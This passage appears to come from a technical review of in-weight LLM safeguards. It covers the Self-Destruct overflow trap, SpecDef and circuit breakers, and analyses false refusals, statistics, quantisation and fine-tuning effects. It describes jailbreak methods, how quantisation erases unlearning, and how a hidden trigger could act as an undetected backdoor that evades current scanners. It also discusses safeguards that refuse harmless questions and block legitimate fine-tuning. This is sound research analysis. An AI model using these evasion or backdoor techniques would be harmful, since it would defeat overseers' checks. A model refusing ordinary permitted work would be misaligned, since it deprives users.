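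False triggers are also unevenly spread. On average, the ten protected models refuse about 9% of the questions in PIQA and in SIQA, 4% in ARC and 2% in OpenBookQA. The likely reason is that the null space suppresses the trap only for text that resembles the 500 harmless prompts used in calibration. Those prompts are short Alpaca instructions, which look quite unlike questions about how to handle an object or why someone behaved badly. Such questions may also have more in common with harmful requests than elementary science questions do. Adding PIQA-style questions to the harmless prompts would be an easy way to test whether the choice of calibration prompts causes the refusals.

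### How it compares with other defences

Katz and colleagues compared the trap with defences that need only the model itself. A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which the model assigns very low probability, so it catches gibberish. Self-Defense asks the model whether a text is harmful, and they tested it separately on the user's prompt and on the model's answer. SmoothLLM runs the model on slightly altered copies of the prompt to see whether an attack still works. Unlike the trap, Self-Defense and SmoothLLM require extra runs of the model.

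The paper reports that Self-Destruct had the lowest attack success rate on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, but its detailed results show two more exceptions. On Falcon3-7B, Self-Defense applied to the prompt averages 4.5% attack success against 6.5% for Self-Destruct, a gap small enough to be chance, and refuses only one harmless question in 400. On Gemma-2-9B, the two tie at 2.0%, although Self-Defense refuses about three times as many harmless questions. On Llama-3.2-1B, SmoothLLM cuts attack success to 1.5% but refuses 13% of harmless questions.

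The comparison also makes the trap look better than it is, because some of its rivals barely worked. On Qwen2.5-3B, none of them changed any attack success rate by more than one point, and SmoothLLM did almost nothing on Mistral-7B. Katz and colleagues left out filters that use a second model because they wanted a model that could protect itself. That is reasonable for their question, but a developer who runs a model as a service would most want a comparison with a filter.

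### How far to trust the figures

With 100 prompts per benchmark, chance alone can move a result by several points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined how to express this uncertainty for small tests. The usual error bar for a share $\hat p$ of $N$ prompts is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}.$$

When $\hat p$ is zero, so is the width, as if 100 prompts without a success proved that there could never be one. In simulations with 100 questions, the interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which shifts the estimate away from zero and never collapses. Applied to some of the results above, the Wilson formula gives these ranges:

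| Result out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 (Qwen2.5-7B, MalwareGen) | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 22 (Qwen2.5-7B, refusals on SIQA) | 15% to 31% |
| 36 (Llama-3.2-3B, refusals on PIQA) | 27% to 46% |

The large effects remain after allowing for sampling error. For Qwen2.5-7B on MalwareGen, the interval around the fall from 36% to 2% is 24 to 44 points. For Llama-3.2-1B on PromptInject, the interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 15, so the measured rise does not show that the trap makes that model easier to attack, though a large benefit is unlikely. These intervals treat the two versions of a model as if they had answered separate sets of prompts. If both answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would usually be more precise, but it needs the individual results.

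Katz and colleagues used a single random seed, and their tables have no error bars. They answered "yes" to the conference checklist's question about whether they reported descriptive statistics, such as error bars, and whether readers can tell a single run from an average.

Chance cannot explain some of the accuracy figures. With the trap added, Falcon3-7B rises from 42% to 86% on ARC and from 59% to 77% on OpenBookQA. Overwriting part of a model's attention should not teach it science, and the unprotected ARC score looks too low. It is 22 points below the score of the smaller Falcon3-3B and 45 points below that of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the developer's model card, *Falcon3-7B-Instruct*, puts Falcon3-7B ten points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B on the harder part of ARC. Most likely the scoring program failed to recognise many of the unprotected model's answers, and the altered attention head changed their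 wording enough for the program to recognise them.

The Llama scores have a similar problem. PIQA offers two answers to each question, so guessing would get about half of them right, yet unprotected Llama-3.2-3B scores 1%. On ARC it scores 9%, and Llama-3.2-1B scores 15%. NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for Llama 3.2 lists 69.1% for the 3B model and 32.8% for the 1B model on the harder part of ARC. The comparison is loose because those figures are for versions without chat training, which were shown 25 worked examples first, but these differences hardly explain a score far below guessing. Accuracy near zero also can't fall much further. With the trap, Llama-3.2-3B breaks down on 36% of the PIQA questions, yet its recorded accuracy rises from 1% to 4%. For the Llama models, the refusal rates are therefore the only usable evidence of the trap's side effects.

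The written account of the results in the appendix also disagrees with the table beside it:

| Model and benchmark | Appendix text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MalwareGen | 67 → 4 | 56 → 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PromptInject | 88 → 1 | 24 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, PromptInject | 48 → 3 | 12 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 43 → 11 | 33 → 9 |
| Falcon3-7B, PromptInject, with the trap | 34 | 7 |

The numbers in the text may come from an earlier run, or from the second judge, Gemma-3-27B, with which Katz and colleagues repeated the scoring. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they report that the two judges ranked the defences in a similar order. Both sets of numbers show large reductions in most models. The size of each reduction is much less certain, and for Falcon3-7B, PromptInject is still a serious problem in one set but not in the other.

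### What a 1% error rate does to real traffic

Half of the calibration prompts for comparing traps were harmful, as were half of the benchmarks, but harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the trap stops 98% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, giving a difference score of 0.97. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

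Of the 1,097 requests that it stops, only about 9% are harmful. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of harmful requests, $d$ the share of them that the trap stops and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it stops, then the share of stops that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

At the 6% average benign refusal rate in Katz and colleagues' tests, the same traffic would produce nearly 6,000 wrong stops for the same 98 correct ones. To keep wrong stops from outnumbering correct ones, the trap could stop no more than about one harmless request in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless test prompts, even if none of them triggered the trap.

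The example also shows a weakness in the difference score, which counts both kinds of error equally. A trap that stops all harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones scores 0.97, the same as a trap that stops 97% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones. In the traffic above, the first trap would stop three more harmful requests than the second, but also 2,997 more harmless ones. A developer who expects mostly ordinary users should weight false triggers far more heavily when choosing the head and the factor, or first set a limit on the false-trigger rate.

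Wrongly stopping a request is worse for the user with Self-Destruct than with a refusal, because a refusal gives the user a sentence to answer, while Self-Destruct gives no explanation and leaves the conversation unusable. Katz and colleagues ran one prompt at a time, so their tests don't show what happens to other users' requests that a server processes in the same batch.

### A passcode as a fingerprint

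A trap that reacts to a secret passcode can show where a model came from. A developer who suspects a company of running an unauthorized copy of its model could send the passcode to the company's service and see whether the model breaks down. Katz and colleagues built such traps into Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, using Alpaca sentences with and without the passcode.

With the passcode "CRASH THE SYSTEM", the difference score was 1 for Gemma and 0.97 for Qwen. With random strings of 12 to 20 characters, Gemma stayed near 1 and Qwen scored 0.95. These errors matter less than they would in a safeguard, because the developer can repeat the check. Even if a model failed on 5% of ordinary prompts without the passcode, it would be extremely unlikely to fail on ten unrelated ones in a row.

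None of the ordinary prompts in the test contained a passcode of any kind, so a trap that reacted to any random string at the end of a sentence would have scored just as well. With such a trap, a user who pasted a password or a product key into a prompt might crash the model. Katz and colleagues could have checked for this by appending strings other than the passcode to the ordinary prompts.

### Bias, or the format of the questions?

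Their other extension targets social bias, but the choice of prompts undermines the conclusion. They replaced the harmful prompts with items from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*), which Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built from 325 handwritten templates. Each item describes a situation involving two people from different social groups and asks a question about one of them. The three possible answers are the first person, the second person and some version of "unknown".

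In one item, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old host a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. With no more information, the right answer is "unknown". Another version adds that the older host greeted everyone eagerly while the younger one couldn't remember some of the names. The right answer is then the 22-year-old, and a model that picks the 78-year-old is following a stereotype rather than the text. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it went against one.

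Katz and colleagues calibrated traps on BBQ items in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, again with Alpaca instructions as the ordinary prompts. They report a difference score of 1 on held-out BBQ items, which they call "complete suppression of biased responses". On the Alpaca prompts, they report 0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the Qwen models. A difference score requires both kinds of prompt, so these figures probably mean that the trap stopped every BBQ item and 1% to 3% of the Alpaca instructions.

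A trap that stops every BBQ item does not separate biased answers from unbiased ones. Bias in this benchmark lies in the answer a model chooses, and every item has a correct, unbiased answer. The trap stops the book-club question even when the text states who forgot the names. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) describes a milder form of this problem, in which a model that declined every socially sensitive question would look unbiased whether or not it was. BBQ includes versions with a stated answer partly to expose such a model, and a protected model would fail all of them.

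The difference in format is a simpler explanation for the perfect score. BBQ items are short scenes with two contrasted people and a question, built from a few hundred templates, while Alpaca instructions are mostly single requests. Almost any method that can distinguish two kinds of text should be able to separate them. Items from the same template may also have appeared in both the calibration and the test, which would make BBQ items even easier to recognise.

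A fairer test would build both sets of prompts from the BBQ templates, but the people in the ordinary set would differ in something like coat colour instead of age or religion. If the trap still separated the two sets, it would be responding to social groups. A quicker test would run the existing traps on SIQA, whose questions also follow short scenes about people. Katz and colleagues report neither test. Even a trap that passed both would detect only that a prompt mentions social groups, so it would also stop a user who wanted help with a complaint about discrimination.

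## Self-Destruct: number formats, fine-tuning and removal

Katz and colleagues tested Self-Destruct on models running in BF16, one prompt at a time. People who download an open-weight model may also convert it to smaller number formats, serve several users at once, or fine-tune it for their own work. These changes affect details of the arithmetic that the overflow trap depends on, so they can break the model for everyone or leave it unprotected.

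### Machines and software

In an appendix, Katz and colleagues report that the trap behaved identically on six types of NVIDIA GPU, the processors on which most language models run. Traps calibrated on NVIDIA hardware also worked on Apple chips, which use different software for the same arithmetic. Neither the trap's behaviour nor the models' performance on ordinary tasks changed across three implementations of attention or with vLLM, a program for serving models to many users.

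The paper's limitations section partly contradicts this. Katz and colleagues write there that performance may vary with the hardware, and they list "cross-platform training and testing scenarios" among the things they did not evaluate. Calibrating on NVIDIA chips and running on Apple's is one such scenario. The appendix gives no figures for the compatibility tests, so they are best read as quick checks.

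The result is still plausible. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states that the same weights produce on different platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google's chips and several makes of ordinary processor. The states almost always differed, but only slightly, because platforms add up long lists of numbers in different orders and round differently along the way. Differences that small would change the trap's behaviour only for a prompt whose query-key product lies almost exactly at the overflow limit. Changing the number format disturbs the computation much more, and Katz and colleagues did not test this.

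### What other number formats would do

The effects described here are inferred from the trap's formulas and the rules of each format, not measured. FP32's largest value is almost the same as BF16's, so Katz and colleagues expect the trap to work in FP32 too.

FP16 is a common choice on older GPUs that cannot compute in BF16, but its largest value is 65,504. In Llama-3.2-1B, a typical entry of the trap's added matrix is about 2 × 10^16, so converting the file to FP16 would turn almost all of these entries into plus or minus infinity. Computing the altered head's query from any hidden state would then mean adding positive and negative infinities, which gives NaN. The model would fail on every prompt, including harmless ones.

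Some conversion programs replace a number that is too large with the largest one the format can hold, but the model would still break. Each entry of the added matrix would keep only its sign, so the matrix would no longer align with the directions that harmless prompts avoid. If the 2,048 entries of a hidden state are each about 1 in size, a typical entry of the query would be about 65,504 × √2048, or 3 million, and would overflow again.

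The user might not suspect a trap, because ordinary models sometimes fail in the same way. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, needed to run Gemma 3 12B on T4 GPUs, which do not support BF16. Google had trained the model in BF16, and in FP16 its activations overflowed and every probability came out as NaN. The researchers switched to FP32, which should also make a model with an overflow trap work again, but FP32 weights take up twice as much memory as FP16 weights.

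A designer could also build a trap for FP16 from the start. To keep the same threshold in Llama-3.2-1B, the destruction factor would have to be about 14 instead of 10^18, and the added weights would be around 0.3, no larger than ordinary ones. However, many fast attention programs hold the query-key products in FP32 even if the weights are in FP16. A product just above FP16's limit of 65,504 does not overflow in FP32, so the trap would stay inactive. The BF16 version avoids this problem only because BF16 and FP32 have nearly the same limit.

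### Eight-bit weights

Many users shrink a model by quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits. A common 8-bit method divides the weights into groups and gives each group a step size $s$. It then stores every weight as a whole number of steps between −127 and 127:

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{127}, \qquad w \approx s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

If a group's largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.5 becomes the integer 50. If someone adds a trap weight of 2 × 10^16 to the group, the step grows to about 1.6 × 10^14. Every ordinary weight in the group is then far smaller than half a step, so it rounds to zero.

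How much damage this does depends on which weights share a step size.

| How the quantised model works | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| One step size for a whole query or key matrix | The layer's other heads lose their queries or keys |
| One step size per column, stored in BF16 or FP32 | The trap probably still works |
| One step size per column, stored in FP16 | The step size overflows and every prompt fails |
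| Whole-number arithmetic throughout | No infinity or NaN can arise, so the trap does not stop the model |

In the first case, all scores in the other heads become zero, so each of those heads averages the values of all the tokens it can attend to. That would ruin one of the model's 16 layers. In the second case, the damage stays within the columns of the altered head, whose original weights the trap has already replaced.

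The trap itself should tolerate rounding fairly well. Each column of $M$, the matrix of trap directions, has length one. If a column's 2,048 entries follow a bell curve, the largest is about 0.08, which gives an 8-bit step of about 0.0006. Rounding would then give a harmless hidden state of length 45 a stray projection of roughly 0.01, or about 0.14 with the coarser steps of a 4-bit format. Both are far below the 6.5 needed for an overflow on a single direction. Real hidden states often have a few very large entries, which would make the errors larger, but the margin is large.

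### Safeguards that rounding erases

Other in-weight safeguards tend to have the opposite problem, because their changes to the weights are too small to survive quantisation. Most recent measurements concern unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. Unlearning usually moves each weight only slightly. For example, if it moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31 and quantisation then rounds weights in steps of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), an 8-bit step is about 16 times smaller than a 4-bit one, so 8-bit formats can often preserve such changes.

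*QUAIL* (2026) reports that, with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of the weights round to the same 4-bit value as before the unlearning. In some settings, this rounding brought back over 80% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) also found that knowledge returned after 4-bit quantisation with every gradient-based method it tested. The methods that survived had hardly changed the model, lowering accuracy on the targeted questions by an average of 1.6 percentage points across 94 experiments. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that undoing a safeguard this way takes no special prompts or training. Someone who only wants to run the model on a cheaper computer can do it by accident.

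Quantisation also damages the knowledge of unprotected models, which complicates these comparisons. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale*, converting an unprotected model to 4 bits lowered its scores on four measures of the targeted knowledge by between about 6 and 12 points. The conversion may therefore account for part of a protected 4-bit model's low score.

Quantisation does not always remove the protection. *KUDA* (2026), which describes an unlearning method that shifts the model's hidden states, found no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models became somewhat worse at other tasks. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery after training the model to a point where small shifts in the weights hardly affect the forgetting. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated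 Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes the quantised model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights alone, so rounding has no weight changes to erase. This gives up the main advantage of an in-weight safeguard, because the protection works only if the user runs the extra step.

The evidence on how quantisation affects trained refusal is mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier work in which quantisation usually weakened safety but sometimes made models refuse more. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a quantisation method designed to restore safety in models that have lost it through fine-tuning. In one test it cut the harmful score from 40.38 to 7.88. Whether quantisation weakens or strengthens safety evidently depends on how it is done as well as on how many bits it leaves. Only a test of the actual trap in the common formats would show how quantisation affects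 Self-Destruct.

### Servers that repair NaN or share a batch

An overflow works as a safeguard only if the surrounding software leaves the resulting error in place, and some software removes such errors to keep a program running. *Orion* (2026) describes a system for training and running models on Apple's Neural Engine that replaces NaN with 0 and infinity with ±65,504 in the gradient values it writes to a file. The system does this during training, not while answering users, but a serving program could include a similar repair.

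The repair's effect on the trap would depend on where it happens, though this too is an inference. If the program replaced the infinite score with a large finite number before softmax, the head would put all its attention on one token, and the model would keep running and probably answer the harmful request. If the program replaced NaN only in the final scores for the next word, the earlier layers would already have lost the content of the prompt. Every word in the vocabulary would get the same score, and the user would see random text. A developer who relies on the trap therefore needs to know how each server handles NaN.

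Servers also process several users' requests in one batch to make better use of the GPU. The matrix multiplications keep each request's numbers in separate rows, and attention only combines tokens from the same request, so an overflow in one conversation should not normally spread to another. Word selection is riskier because, if the program draws the next word for the whole batch in a single operation, one row of NaN can make it fail for everyone. Some quantised systems also set one step size for all the activations in a batch, and a NaN there would corrupt every request.

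NaN values could also spread through reused memory. A server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and later gives the same memory to a different conversation. Programs often exclude leftover entries by multiplying them by zero, but zero times NaN is still NaN. On a badly designed server, a single harmful prompt could therefore interrupt service for many people, and someone might send one deliberately. Katz and colleagues gave the protected models only one prompt at a time, so their tests do not rule this out.

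### A model that nobody can fine-tune

The trap also stops fine-tuning. Katz and colleagues tried to fine-tune protected models on Alpaca's everyday instructions, and separately on harmful and harmless prompts from their calibration collection. They varied the batch size from 1 to 10, used two training algorithms and three types of GPU, and tried gradient clipping, which shortens overly long gradients. Every run failed at the first step, with NaN gradients for every example, including harmless ones that do not set off the trap when the model processes them outside training.

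Subtracting a NaN gradient from a weight makes the weight NaN, so a training program that applied the update would ruin its copy of the model. A program that checks for NaN would skip the update, and the model would learn nothing from it. Gradient clipping can't help, because a NaN gradient has no defined length to scale down.

Katz and colleagues suggest that the large values in the altered head make the gradients unstable, but they do not trace the NaN to a particular operation. Large values alone cannot fully explain the NaN. On a harmless prompt, the altered head gives all its attention to one token, even if the scores change slightly. In exact arithmetic, the gradient through the head would therefore be zero, and the rest of the model could still learn.

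Rounding is a likely cause, though this is a guess. To save memory, many attention programs recompute the scores when they calculate the gradient instead of storing them. Near 10^32, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 10^25 apart. If the recomputed score differs in its last digit, the program may have to raise $e$ to a power of about 10^25, which overflows. In that case the failure would depend on the training program as well as on the weights, and a different program might get a usable gradient from the same file.

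Katz and colleagues present the failed runs as resistance to harmful fine-tuning. The trap would stop an attacker who doesn't know about it and uses ordinary tools, but it would also stop a hospital adapting the model to its own records or a student trying to improve the model's Welsh. Adapting models is a large part of why people download them. By July 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5 7B (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*). The trap is selective about prompts but doesn't distinguish harmful retraining from harmless retraining. *Self-Destructive Language Models* and *CTRAP* try to make only harmful retraining fail.

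This drawback is smaller for a provider that keeps the weights private. It could fine-tune the unprotected model first and then add the trap, since building one requires only running the model on the calibration prompts. Any later fine-tuning would also have to start from the unprotected copy.

### What a missing gradient proves

The same disturbance affects attackers who use gradients to search for jailbreaks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly uses the gradient to choose which tokens to replace until the model starts to comply. When Katz and colleagues ran it against a protected Llama-3.2, the loss stayed flat and the gradients were invalid from the start. They also generated strings against an unprotected model and tried them on its protected version. None produced a harmful answer, though they do not report how many they tried.

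The transfer test is better evidence than the direct attack, and the model's structure helps explain its result. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so text added after a request cannot change the request's hidden states. If the request alone pushes one of its tokens past the overflow threshold, no text added after it can prevent the failure. Katz and colleagues observed that the overflow occurred near the end of the original request, before the added string could have any effect.

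This argument does not apply to a reworded request, because different words produce different hidden states from the start. A failed direct gradient attack is also little evidence against harmful prompts of this kind, because they may exist even if the gradients gave the search no direction to follow. An attacker can search without gradients, for example by asking another language model to rewrite the request and observing the replies. The PAIR jailbreaks came from such a method, and some of them worked on the protected models even though nobody had adapted them to the trap. A search that took the protected model's failures into account might well do better.

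### Slowing all training on purpose

Spectral deformation (SpecDef) also makes a model hard to fine-tune, but that is its only purpose, and it has no trap for prompts. Training can take only short steps where the loss curves sharply, so Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, rewrite the weights to greatly increase this curvature without changing the model's outputs.

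Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model's output is the product $ab$, and training tries to bring it to a target $t$. With the loss $\tfrac12(ab-t)^2$, a small step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the error $ab-t$ roughly as follows:

$$\text{new error} \approx \big(1-\eta(a^2+b^2)\big) \times \text{old error}.$$

If $a = b = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each step removes a fifth of the error. With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 1000$, the output is still 1, but the same learning rate would multiply the error by about −100,000. The error shrinks only if the learning rate is below about 2 × 10^−6. In a large model, other weights would hardly move at such a rate, so fine-tuning would achieve very little. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models stop learning below a rate of about 10^−6.

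Rosati and colleagues call the general idea a "lower-max spectral reparameterization", a change to a model that raises the largest singular value of the Hessian to at least a chosen number $c$ while altering the model's outputs by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one can raise the Hessian's largest singular value by raising that of a single weight matrix. For plain gradient descent, their bound on the number of training steps grows with the square of the curvature.

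To build the safeguard, they choose a few layers and decompose each weight matrix with an SVD, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. They multiply the $k$ largest singular values by a number $\alpha$, which gives a new diagonal matrix $\tilde\Sigma$, and insert an extra layer $C$ that cancels the change:

$$W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad C = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top, \qquad CW' = U\Sigma V^\top = W.$$

The procedure needs no calibration set, because it does not distinguish between kinds of text. It takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. The outputs do not change in exact arithmetic, and the measured differences were small. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on four benchmarks of general ability moved by at most one point. But the extra layers make the model larger. SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, grew from about 360 million to 876 million parameters when Rosati and colleagues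 treated every layer.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with $k = 25$ in five randomly chosen layers. First, they took a version that had unlearned hazardous biology and retrained it on that subject at five learning rates. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% on a biology test after an average of 26 to 120 steps. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run broke the model within about a dozen steps, and accuracy stayed around 20%. In a second test, they fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests. With the same $\alpha$, some runs at the lowest learning rate still succeeded. With $\alpha$ at one million, all runs at all five rates failed. Like Katz and colleagues, they count a ruined model as a successful defence.

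SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training, though this makes the model larger. In their tests on SmolLM2-360M, the attacker's model needed about four times as many parameters as the protected version with $\alpha$ at 100,000, and about ten times as many with $\alpha$ at ten million. At the higher setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, a delay that would inconvenience a hobbyist but hardly matter to a government. The researchers recommend such methods for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's refusal training, and conclude that slower training alone cannot provide security against a determined attacker.

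Self-Destruct inflates singular values far more than SpecDef does. Its formula implies that the matrix it adds to Llama-3.2-1B has a largest singular value of at least 2.8 × 10^18, and no extra layer cancels the effect. The theorem about restoring fast training does not strictly apply here, because it covers only changes that leave the model's outputs alone. Still, it gives little reason to expect lasting resistance from large weights. The two designs probably also share a weakness in everyday use. Rosati and colleagues tried quantisation as an attack on SpecDef and found that it immediately made the model unstable. They take this as a sign of resistance, but it is a defect for users who only want to fit the model onto a laptop.

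### A hidden stop condition

Katz and colleagues concede that an informed person who holds the weights can find and reverse the trap, so among people with the weights it can stop only those who do not know about it. This gives the developer a reason to keep the trap secret, and a secret condition that disables a model is very close to what security researchers call a backdoor.

Self-Destruct's discussion section warns that users may see the hidden trigger as a backdoor and trust the model less, and its ethics statement warns of misuse. The builder chooses which prompts make the model fail, so someone could make a popular model fail on questions about a political party or a competitor's products, then upload the altered file under the original name. With the passcode version, anyone who learned the passcode could also crash a service running the model.

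Existing scanners would probably miss the trap that Katz and colleagues insert. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models that looks for backdoors inserted by training. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then searches those fragments for text that captures the model's attention or forces a fixed output. Katz and colleagues insert their trap by direct calculation, without training on examples, so the model has none to memorise. Microsoft also cautions that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, and the passcode is a trigger of this kind.

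Zhong and Raghunathan compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from. They apply an SVD to the differences and watch for inputs that produce unusual activations along the main directions of change. On 13 models with backdoors, their method caught between 44% and 100% of triggered outputs, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary inputs. However, it examines only the matrices that write a layer's results back into the hidden state. Self-Destruct changes the query and key weights, so the matrices it inspects would be identical in both models. Including the query and key weights would expose the change if the auditor has the original model, but a developer who builds the trap in before release may never publish that model.

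An auditor who sends harmful prompts would notice the safeguard version at once, because the model would break down. The passcode version would stay hidden unless the auditor guessed the passcode. If the auditor's software repairs NaN, the auditor could also see normal answers from a model that fails on its users' machines. Self-Destruct was not designed to behave differently across platforms, but Loose and colleagues built a backdoor that does so by responding to the hardware. Their model wrote vulnerable code about three times as often on the targeted platform as elsewhere.

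The obvious remedy is to disclose the trap when releasing the model. This has almost no downside for a hosted model, since customers cannot access the weights. For an open-weight model, disclosure explains the crashes and failed fine-tuning to honest users, but it also alerts everyone else to a trap they could try to remove.

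## Circuit breakers: derailing harmful text as it forms

Self-Destruct usually stops a model before it writes anything, because one token of the prompt is enough to cause an overflow. Circuit breakers are an older design that can also act later, after a jailbreak has worked and the model has begun a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues trained models so that the hidden states of harmful text lose their usual direction and the text becomes incoherent (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

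Zou and colleagues started from the fact that nobody can list every jailbreak. A model that writes bomb-making instructions must represent those instructions internally as it writes, and they held that this representation does not depend on the attack that led to it. If so, a developer needs only examples of harmful answers, and the safeguard should also work against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Much of the later evidence concerns whether this assumption is true.

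### Turning hidden states away from their old direction

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays unchanged as a reference. The other gets small trainable additions through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Hidden states in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries, so a square matrix with that many rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced the method on this model with a rank of 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a matrix of this size, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, and only these change during training. Afterwards, the developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W$ without changing the model's usual file size or speed.

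At each step, both copies process the same harmful text, and the training program compares their hidden states at layers 10 and 20. If $h$ is a hidden state in the reference copy and $h'$ the corresponding one in the trained copy, the harmful term of the loss is

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Zou and colleagues call this procedure representation rerouting. Suppose hidden states had two entries and some harmful text produced (5, 0) in the reference copy:

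| Hidden state in the trained copy | Cosine similarity to (5, 0) | Harmful term |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 4) | −0.6 | 0 |

The loss term for harmful text stops changing the vector once it reaches (0, 5), at a right angle to the old one. Without ReLU, training would keep turning the vector until it pointed the opposite way, at (−5, 0). A right angle is enough to derail the harmful text because the later layers learned to use the old direction, and the new vector has no component along it.

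Length does not affect the harmful term, so (0, 50) would score the same as (0, 5). Zou and colleagues observed that hidden states often grew much longer when the safeguard acted, although nothing in the loss rewards this. The term also doesn't specify a new direction. Only two directions are at right angles to the old one in two dimensions, but there are infinitely many in 4,096 dimensions, and training may settle on any of them. Self-Destruct, by contrast, calculates its directions from the null space of harmless prompts.

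A second term keeps ordinary text in place. For text from a separate, harmless set, it measures the distance between the two copies' hidden states:

$$L_r = \|h - h'\|_2.$$

If a harmless hidden state drifts from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4), this retain term is 0.5. Unlike the harmful term, it penalises changes in length as well as direction.

The total loss combines the two with weights that change during training. At step $t$ of $T$,

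$$L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with $\alpha$ set to 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for Mistral-7B. For Llama, the weight on the harmful term falls from almost 10 to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain term, which penalises drift on harmless text, rises from almost 0 to 2.5 and then 5. If the harmful term were 0.8 and the retain term 0.5, the retain term would contribute about 17% of the loss halfway through and 38% at the end. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting harmful text, then increasingly on limiting damage to everything else. It took 20 minutes on one GPU.

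### The two datasets

The calibration set has a harmful part and a harmless part. For the harmful part, Zou and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They removed any that shared too much wording with HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The harmless part, or retain set, combines UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instructional conversations, with XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are safe to answer.

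Models that already refuse harmful requests need two adjustments to the training. Training has to produce the hidden states of a harmful answer, but a harmful request may produce the hidden states of a refusal instead. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept only the answers. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average attack success rate across six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep its ability to decline politely. Leaving the refusals out lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but reduced the model's general ability.

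The choice of harmful examples also limits what the safeguard covers. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected against other kinds of harm better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

### Gibberish, refusals and halts

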